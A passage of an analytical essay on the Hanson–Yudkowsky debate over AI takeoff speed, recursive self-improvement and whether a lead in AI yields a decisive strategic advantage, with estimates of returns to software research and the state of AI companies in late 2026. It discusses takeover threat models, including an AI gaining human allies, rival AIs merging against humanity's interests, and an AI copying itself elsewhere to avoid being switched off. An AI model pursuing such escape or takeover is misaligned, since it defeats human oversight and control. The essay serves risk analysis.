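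That reply kept the evidence from counting against the theory, and Hanson was right to ask what other evidence could test it. But his own trend rests on three eras and the two jumps between them, which is very little data for forecasting a fourth era. He gave the pattern a one-quarter to one-half chance of not continuing.

### Many small parts or a few deep insights

Hanson's other argument was about what makes a mind capable. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it planned to work in secret until it could take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than anyone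 else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson later made the same point about cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, he argued, yet nobody fears that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities and use it to dominate the world. He thought that cities work because people have got many details right, and that minds are similar.

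Hanson and Yudkowsky eventually put this as a question about "architecture", a system's basic design, and "content", everything the system has accumulated within that design. If content matters most, projects can share it and none will get far ahead, but if architecture matters most, one team with a few brilliant ideas might get far ahead of the others. Hanson calculated that even twenty such ideas, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its ability by only about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough to overpower the world.

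Hanson and Yudkowsky's test case was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written EURISKO. That work had convinced Lenat that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, so his staff spent years typing in common-sense facts. Hanson found this approach reasonable. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless, because a program can store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without understanding any of the words. He said that even a Moon-sized computer running Cyc would not worry him.

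Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers all used different designs, so two AIs that had each learned about apples would store that knowledge in incompatible forms. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts with many different designs and then settles on a few standards. He argued that early researchers wanted to publish something new, but companies with customers would want their products to work together.

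### When the AI improves the thing that improves it

Yudkowsky's central argument was that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking methods would improve recursively, using the improved methods to look for the next improvement. Humans, by contrast, have invented science, writing and computers with brains they could not redesign.

He compared this to a savings bond that pays $10 a year in interest. If the owner spends the interest, the yearly payment stays at $10, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the investment grows exponentially. He wrote an ordinary process as y = f(t), where progress depends on time, and a recursive one as dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made.

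The simplest version of this idea is the growth law

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the AI's ability to improve AI, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, c sets the overall pace, and k determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. When k is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. When k is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of improvement.

Each doubling of I takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If k is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so I keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. If k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The following table starts all three cases at I = 1 with c = 1 per year.

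| Years elapsed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the law must fail at some point for any k above 1. With k at 1.5 and these starting values, it must fail before the two years are up, though it could describe a very large increase before then.

Yudkowsky thought that a recursive process of self-improvement would nearly always either stall or explode. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, stalls after speeding itself up once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would stall like this. He thought a smooth rise at a pace comfortable for humans was very unlikely,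 because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

His evidence that returns would not diminish too soon came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Natural selection reached that size without needing ten times as long for each new step, even though it works by blind trial and error. He argued that an intelligent designer should do at least as well. He also listed many flaws in human thinking that an AI could avoid.

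Hanson said he did not see why visible flaws implied easy progress. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He also thought Yudkowsky's equation left out too much. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up while others slow them down, and the result has usually been steady exponential growth. Anyone who models only two factors that reinforce each other can get growth that goes to infinity.

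### What each side has to believe about k

A foom requires k to stay above 1 over a wide range of ability within one project. Hanson's account of history implies that k is about 1 for the whole economy and that c jumps at the start of each era. He can therefore accept extremely fast growth without accepting a k above 1.

Whether AI would improve in one place depends partly on whose ability is on the right-hand side of the equation. If a project improves mainly by using its own AI, then I is that project's ability. If it improves mainly by using everyone's published methods, chips and tools, then I is the ability of the whole field, and all projects improve together.

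Suppose two projects each improve only by their own efforts, and one starts 10% ahead. If k is 1, the lead stays at 10%. If k is 0.5, it shrinks to about 5% after 1.9 years. If k is 1.5, the leader is about 200 times as capable as its rival after the same time. But if the projects share everything, both make the same gains, and a 10% lead soon becomes trivial whatever k is. So if Hanson was right about sharing, his case didn't depend on the value of k.

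Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made his case more carefully and called for using economists' methods to settle the question. It compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. That average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

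He sorted views of AI by a similar multiplier for mental work. (He also called it k, but it is not the exponent in the growth law. A constant multiplier above 1, with rounds of equal length, gives only exponential growth, which corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1.)

- **Below 1, a "fizzle":** Each round of improvement yields less than the last. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone.
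- **Slightly above 1, "combustion":** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
- **Far above 1, with quick returns, an "explosion":** The AI rewrites its software or obtains far more hardware, without having to wait for anyone to build new chip factories.

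The "quick" in "quick returns" matters because delays slow growth. The reaction in the Chicago reactor doubled slowly because it depended on a few neutrons that arrived late. With the same multiplier but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI with excellent ideas could likewise improve slowly if it had to wait months to try each one.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how such delays affect the growth law in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The law treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, and each new model takes time to design and train. If every round takes at least some minimum time, ability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain per round. It could do so only if the rounds shortened toward zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

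An AI that improves in separate rounds can still improve very quickly, even though its ability never becomes infinite. Suppose each round adds the square of the AI's current ability, which starts at 2. Its ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At six months a round, this takes two years. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

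Ord also pointed out that the value of k depends on how one measures ability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Steady improvement implies a k of 0, and exponential improvement implies a k of 1. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that k is above or below 1 has no clear meaning unless the unit is specified.

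### Why a young AI might trade, and why research might not need one agent

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who became president of the Foresight Institute in 2009, had already questioned in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) whether an AI would want to improve itself alone. He argued that an AI at about the human level would be one more worker in an economy full of people and companies that already make better chips and software. It would usually gain more by selling the work it did best and buying improvements from specialists, just as people who want a faster computer usually buy one instead of designing their own processor.

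Suppose an AI can make itself 1 unit better with an hour of rewriting its own code, or earn enough in an hour of paid work to buy 5 units of improvement from others. The AI should do the paid work, and its progress will depend on what its suppliers can offer. It should rewrite its own code instead if it becomes six times as good at doing so while its wages and suppliers stay the same, or if the improvements it needs are not for sale, perhaps because rivals keep them secret. So Hall's argument is strong for a young AI but weakens as the AI advances beyond what the market can offer. It gives a reason to think an early foom from one obscure computer is less likely, but it doesn't settle what a very advanced system would do.

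Drexler accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of recursive improvement but rejected the idea that it had to happen inside one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described "comprehensive AI services", in which separate AI services could take over the tasks of AI research one after another. These tasks include collecting data, proposing designs, training models, finding bugs, and building new services. Progress would speed up further progress and could become very fast, but no part of the system would need to rewrite itself or have plans for the world.

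In Drexler's picture, AI can improve very quickly without anyone building the kind of agent that Yudkowsky feared. But one company could own all the services Drexler describes, and it might then pull ahead of every other. Drexler also assumes that developers will prefer a collection of specialised services to one general system, whereas they have since favoured general systems.

### Scaling, which neither side put at the centre

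The largest advances since 2008 came from training general neural networks on more data with more computing power. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training. In 2017 Google researchers published a neural network design called the transformer. In 2020 OpenAI trained a very large transformer, GPT-3, to predict the next word in text mostly from the internet. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, although nobody had built a separate part for any of these tasks.

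Hanson and Yudkowsky had both dismissed something close to this. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky recalled that when he was asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "I think emphatically not". He mocked the plan of buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural network on it, because its supporters didn't understand how intelligence worked. They still don't understand it, but the plan has gone much better than he expected.

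Yudkowsky admitted part of this in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. He said he had focused on an interesting way for AI to advance, and on his best argument against Hanson, and so had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, "through rapid scaling and generalization in a more boring way". When he and Hanson debated, putting 10,000 specialised chips on a problem was not a well-known way to make real progress.

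Yudkowsky did not give up the argument about recursion, but said he had always meant it to describe how an AI would go far beyond the human level, not how AI would get there. His posts from 2008 mostly support this, since he wrote that a newly built AI would be a "baby" that programmers would have to push along until it could improve itself. He had also suggested that a slowly improving AI might suddenly speed up if it got thousands of times more hardware. Ngo reasonably replied that if people in 2008 had known a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less confident that recursion was the key to the subject.

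Hanson's errors were about as large. He thought that emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, would probably arrive before hand-written AI, and he took seriously the view of older researchers that success by hand-coding was many decades away. He expected serious AI projects to want Cyc's knowledge, but today's leading models did not need it. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Today's models do so by training on billions of pages of human writing, a route he had ruled out.

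Hanson has done better on the question of whether AI would improve in one place. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their products on it. By late 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download were some months behind. The transformer was the kind of architectural insight Yudkowsky thought decisive, but it spread as Hanson expected. Companies have since become more secretive about their methods, so this case is only limited evidence that the next such idea will spread too.

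DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, is the best early evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as a simple, general method overtaking years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was a narrow and unusually well-defined problem, and that one jump in Go was weak evidence about general ability. Language models have since weakened that answer, because a fairly simple method has worked across a very wide range of tasks.

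Hanson has kept to his main forecast. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he named AI as the most likely cause of the next growth era, whether as brain emulations or in some more alien form. He expected the transition to take about a decade, up from the few years at most he had predicted in 2008, and thought another transition to even faster growth might follow within a year or two. He considered a decade "plenty of time" for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with AI's goals. That reassurance would be much weaker if the transition took only a few years.

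The economist Bryan Caplan thought in 2016 that Hanson had won the debate. In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky offered a test of his own view. He would be "pretty shocked" if life was going on as usual two years after an AI could pass as human in an hour-long conversation that tested every ability such a conversation can test. This is one of his few predictions with a time limit. Chatbots can already pass as human in short conversations, but that doesn't require matching people at everything an hour of questioning might cover, so it is hard to say whether the two years have started. Ordinary economic growth in the meantime would not count against him, since he has said he expects the economy to look normal almost until the end.

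### How much of AI research AI now does

AI now contributes to AI research. Ord lists systems that found better training methods, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new models and ran experiments to improve them. Anthropic put AI's share of its code at over 90% for September 2026. Research there is not necessarily ten times faster as a result, because writing code is only one part of research and the other parts can limit the overall pace.

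If coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team finishes a project in 60% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.7 times. Even if AI did 90% of all the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to ten times. Hanson's point about many separate parts applies here, because the slowest part limits the overall speed. But each further part that AI takes over raises the limit, and automating the last few parts raises it most. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the researcher Tom Davidson's work, describes early systems that speed up research a little and later ones that do the vast majority of it, so that a gradual takeoff ends much faster than it began.

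People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust companies' estimates of their own speedups when those estimates come from asking staff.

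METR has also measured the length of task that models can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in early 2025. At that rate it would reach eight hours by late 2026, and today's best models do often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

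This steady doubling fits neither a stall nor a foom. Yudkowsky thought smooth growth very unlikely for a system that improves itself, but people still did most of the research during those years, so we can't use the trend to test his claim. We also can't conclude that k is 1, because companies were spending far more on chips and staff each year, and rapidly growing inputs can produce exponential progress even when k is well below 1.

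According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now think an overnight foom is plausible, mainly because experiments and training runs take time, though a large leap within months remains possible. Research on self-improvement has meanwhile become an ordinary academic subject. Mingchen Zhuge, an organiser of a workshop on it at the machine-learning conference ICLR, told Foom, a publication named after the old debate, that the field was at "an early stage".

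### Estimates of the returns to software research

Economists have tried to estimate k for software, where AI could improve itself without waiting for new chip factories. They avoid the question of how to measure intelligence by measuring efficiency, or how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Their usual model, which Ord sets out, has two parameters:

- **λ (lambda)** measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%.
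- **β (beta)** measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the technology improves.

Better software does not create more human researchers, so β slows progress while humans do the research. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the growth law applies with k = 1 + λ − β. Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, because each gain adds more research effort than the next gain requires.

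Davidson and Tom Houlden used such a model in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their middle estimate for λ divided by β was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, k is 1.1 at the middle estimate and ranges from 0.1 to about 1.4. They gave fully automated research roughly a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

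These numbers point slightly towards acceleration, but the range includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. They also come from periods when humans did the research and the supply of chips was growing. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If a company has a million AI researchers but can run only a thousand experiments at once, most of the researchers will be waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) examines this with data from four leading AI companies. Under one set of assumptions, extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. After allowing for the growing size of the experiments that matter most, Whitfill and Wu found that extra researchers could hardly make up for it.

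### The measurement that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes at a company where AI does nearly all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. If the first doubling took 6 months, the second 4.8 and the third about 3.8, each would take 80% as long as the one before, which implies a k of about 1.3. If they took 6, 8 and 11 months, k would be about 0.6, and software alone would not produce an explosion. The supply of chips must stay fixed because otherwise faster progress could come from buying more hardware rather than from AI improving itself. Several doublings are needed because a single fast one might be luck.

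Settling whether takeoff is local would require taking the same measurement at the company's closest rivals. If Hanson is right, they would repeat each advance within a few months, by copying it or finding it themselves. If the leader's doubling times kept getting shorter while its rivals' did not, and the rivals could no longer reproduce its results, Yudkowsky would have been right about locality as well as speed.

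Only the companies have the data, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. The result might also arrive late. If doublings took 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months and the pattern continued, the first three would take nearly 15 months and all the rest would take about 15 more. Real limits would interrupt the pattern before then, but a government that waited for the first three doublings would have used half its time.

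## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

A project whose AI improves faster than its rivals' gains a lead, but not necessarily control. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to give it control a "decisive strategic advantage", which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage might choose not to use it. If it does use it, and nobody can undo the result, the world has a singleton.

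People usually describe leads in AI in months. A lead in months says little about power until one knows how fast everyone is improving.

### How much six months is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months ahead of the other, and their ability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's ability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's, where L is the lead (here six months) and D is the doubling time.

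| Ability doubles every | Six-month lead | One-month lead | One-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| Month | 64 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Week | 67 million times | 20 times | 2 times |

Companies are often 1.4 times as capable as their rivals, and nobody fears that they will take over the world. But if capability doubles every week, a six-month lead makes the leader about 67 million times as capable, an advantage that is hard to imagine. If the rival can cut the gap to one week, the leader is only twice as capable. Whether a lead becomes lasting dominance therefore depends heavily on how quickly knowledge spreads compared with how quickly it grows.

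These ratios measure ability at whatever is doubling, not power. An AI that is 64 times as good at designing weapons still needs somebody or something to build them. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet historians still disagree about whether it could have conquered the Soviet Union. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, Joshua Fox suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another reader answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, land and industry to Germany. Grace thought this approach might have worked for a country as large as the United States, but that a small group would have struggled to use it.

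### Bostrom's case for one winner

Bostrom found that the leader in past technological races was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. With a lead that size, several projects will go through takeoff together if it lasts decades, but if it lasts a week, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. Even a rival that has already started may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress could be much faster near the end than at the beginning.

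He also thought an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. People are often unwilling to gamble. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the United States would probably have refused a plan with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. An AI that wanted the resources of other galaxies might accept those odds. Human conspirators also have to trust one another, while an AI could work with copies of itself.

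Fox's other example was the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men with better weapons defeated empires of millions. Other readers objected that the Spaniards had a lot of help from local rebels and from diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written a good deal about AI takeovers, replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. The AI would not need to be stronger than humanity if enough people thought helping it would serve their own interests.

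Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument about countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But he thinks China could become competitive unless American laboratories protect their secrets much better. If he is right about that, the advantage might not last long enough for anyone to use it.

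### Theft, imitation and purchase

Grace's summary includes a reply to Bostrom by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that small groups rarely keep a powerful technology to themselves and normally sell or lease it, because it earns more when more people use it. In a war, he said, they have more reason to keep it secret, but allies then share technology with each other until "at most a handful of competing factions" remain.

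Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. Another reader, Diego Caleiro, replied that a project would only have to beat the world's armies, and could steal what it did not make. Christiano thought a company that suddenly became very rich would be more likely to have its property seized by a government than to rob everyone else successfully.

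Caleiro was right that the whole economy is the wrong comparison, but a company with brilliant software and no soldiers is in a weak position until the software can replace soldiers. Budgets have also grown, so the increase required is now much smaller. By Christiano's estimate, a company spending $100 billion a year would need a 100-fold increase.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but argued that one project might still win. Iron steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and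 technology companies sometimes have leads that long. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would end up able to take over the world.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial machines secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, since it has far fewer people than a national economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb.

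He later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is one year behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has 100 secrets, the rival is only about five weeks behind. The leader would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

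Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The table above assumes this kind of race, in which each project relies on its own discoveries. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for published research and tools that anyone can buy. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

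I think the correction is right, and it helps Hanson more than Yudkowsky. But its importance depends on how much of each company's progress comes from published research that its rivals can also use. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to win. When companies stop publishing, they all have less shared research to draw on, which makes the race more like the one in the table.

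### Whether a leader can do without everyone else

A leader also depends on other people. Hanson (2001), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency (autarky). He suspected they do so because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but small groups that trade with everyone else also improve and remain far ahead.

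Hanson wrote that one group could take over the world only if some technology could advance through work in its own field alone, and if those advances were enough for control. He knew of no such technology. Even molecular nanotechnology could directly make only factory equipment cheap, and that equipment accounted for about 5% of the economy. Making all manufacturing cheap would also require AI good enough to run the factories.

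Yudkowsky accepted part of this seven years later in *Total Nano Domination*, written during his debate with Hanson. He imagined a hundred groups racing to build machines that can copy themselves, with one group succeeding a week before the others. By one calculation, such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But he pointed out that having them would not let the group govern anything. It would still have to design weapons or a means of surveillance, which could take much longer than a week. Machines that made 50% or 90% of their own parts would also come before machines that made all of them, so the leading group's rivals would probably not be far behind.

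He worried about what happens later, once a technology "swallows its own supply chain". Today, when a laboratory makes a battery 50% better, the discovery makes the news, but the battery often never reaches the shops. If factories could rebuild every weapon within minutes, the same discovery could cause a military crisis. A discovery that made artificial researchers think 50% faster would also speed up the search for the next one. He thought races would become much less stable in such a world, even if everyone started level.

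No AI company has come close to taking over its supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Google also builds models that compete with Anthropic's. If Google's managers believed that Anthropic was about to take over the world, they could switch off a large part of the hardware Anthropic uses.

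This is a real check, but it works only if the supplier notices in time and wants to act. A supplier that earns billions from a customer has an incentive to believe the customer's reassurances. An AI might also copy itself to other computers before anyone turned it off.

Google is the closest to being self-sufficient. It has a leading laboratory, and Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. It still depends on other companies to manufacture them.

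### Whether many powers would stay many

Mark Gubrud argued at a Foresight Institute conference that if nobody won at first and several AI powers of similar strength emerged, this could be dangerous in itself. Nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but he thought fully automated arms production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start its military build-up first, for fear of starting too late.

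A multipolar world may also have trouble lasting because it ends the first time one power defeats the others for good or they all merge. If the yearly chance of this stays constant, however small, it will eventually happen. At 1% a year, the multipolar world has about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years and a 13% chance of lasting 200.

Rival AIs might merge to avoid a war. If two AIs had a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy half of what they both wanted, fighting would be worth 30 out of 100 to the stronger AI and 20 to the weaker one. A joint successor that gave 60% of its effort to the stronger AI's goals and 40% to the weaker one's would be worth 60 and 40. They could instead agree on a border, but each would then have to keep watching in case the other found a decisive weapon. A joint successor removes that worry if both can check what they are building.

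Such a deal need not include people. Yudkowsky warned that even if many unfriendly AI projects advanced together and traded with one another, they might reach their own compromise and "eat the biosphere". Like Bostrom, he feared a wasteful race into space and endless spending on defence. So even if no AI improved quickly enough to take over, he wanted a central authority, perhaps an operating system for the world with a top-level account controlled by majority vote.

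The argument from instability is weakest in its assumption that the risk stays constant. States have existed side by side for thousands of years, and many empires that seemed permanent broke up. A yearly risk that halves every decade might never add up to much. The argument needs some reason to think that advanced AI would keep the risk from declining and would also prevent a winner from breaking up later. Gubrud and Yudkowsky offer reasons to expect the first, and an AI that never dies and never quarrels with its own copies might achieve the second, but nobody has experience of either.

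Hanson was more worried about what people would do if they believed the argument. If every side thinks the winner will take everything, each may treat the others as enemies in a total war, and the belief can become self-fulfilling. He thought AI projects could cause serious conflict by announcing plans for their AI to take over the world, particularly if no AI could easily do so. Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat".

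Yudkowsky replied that this kind of self-fulfilling belief matters only when progress is moderately abrupt. If progress is smooth enough, no project can win even if they all keep secrets. If it is somewhat more abrupt, one project will win unless the projects share what they learn. If it comes in sudden jumps, the first project to make such a jump can win no matter how much the projects shared beforehand. He thought nanotechnology was probably in the middle case and AI was in the last. Hanson wanted a much better argument that AI would advance in sudden jumps, since he thought nobody had ever seen a technology that did.

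### Who is ahead in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that "a handful" of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems. When Epoch estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, it counts five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The best recent evidence that some leading AI companies are about equally advanced comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own later that day. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, put the gap at about four hours.

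Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has written a long survey of P versus NP, compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs concern the permanent, a number computed from an n × n grid of numbers. They show that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Anthropic proved that the circuit needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound of about exp((log n)^(5/4)). Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Both papers compress the problem in a difficult way and finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. He also mentioned that both companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

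OpenAI and Anthropic released the same result on the same day, but they may have found it at different times. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and published when it saw Anthropic's, or Anthropic may have hurried because it expected OpenAI to publish. Still, Zhang reports that the proofs differ in some key steps, and a company that had copied its rival would be unlikely to end up with a weaker bound. So each company probably had a system able to solve the problem, and neither was far enough ahead to be the only one with such a system for long. This is a good reason to doubt that either had a decisive advantage in November, but it provides little information about the other three companies.

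People can also buy access to such ability without building a frontier model themselves. Aaronson writes that on the same day, three researchers posted a faster method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points, another problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The size of the gap depends on the test.

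| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking and computer security, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking and computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The first figure is from Epoch AI, which describes the gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The August figure is from the British government's AI institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The October figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Developers can train their models to do well on tests whose questions are public, so I would give more weight to tests whose questions are private.

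All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Anthropic used an internal research version of Claude for its VP ≠ VNP proof, so the gap between open models and the best existing models is larger than the table suggests. How much the gap matters depends on how fast AI improves. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubled every seven months up to early 2025. At that rate, a model four months behind could complete tasks about two-thirds as long as the leading model could, and a model seven months behind could complete tasks half as long, so someone with the weaker model would be at a disadvantage but not helpless.

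Computing power is less evenly spread than ideas. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Epoch AI also says Nvidia designs most of the chips, so even the largest owners share a supplier.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Their combined share may grow, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing at a faster rate than the world's total.

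If OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the computing power, everyone else has about six to nine times as much. OpenAI could therefore do as much AI work as the rest of the world combined if its software got about eight times as much from each chip. A six-month lead over everyone else would be enough if software efficiency doubled every two months. An eightfold advantage would be much easier to reach than Christiano's 10,000-fold increase, but doing half of the world's AI work is still a long way from controlling its armies.

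### When a few people control the leader

Companies do not always sell their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because it was so good at hacking, so that they could use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Other customers therefore waited about two months, and even then their access was limited. A two-month lead is a modest advantage at today's pace, but if ability doubled every week, it would mean about 400 times the ability.

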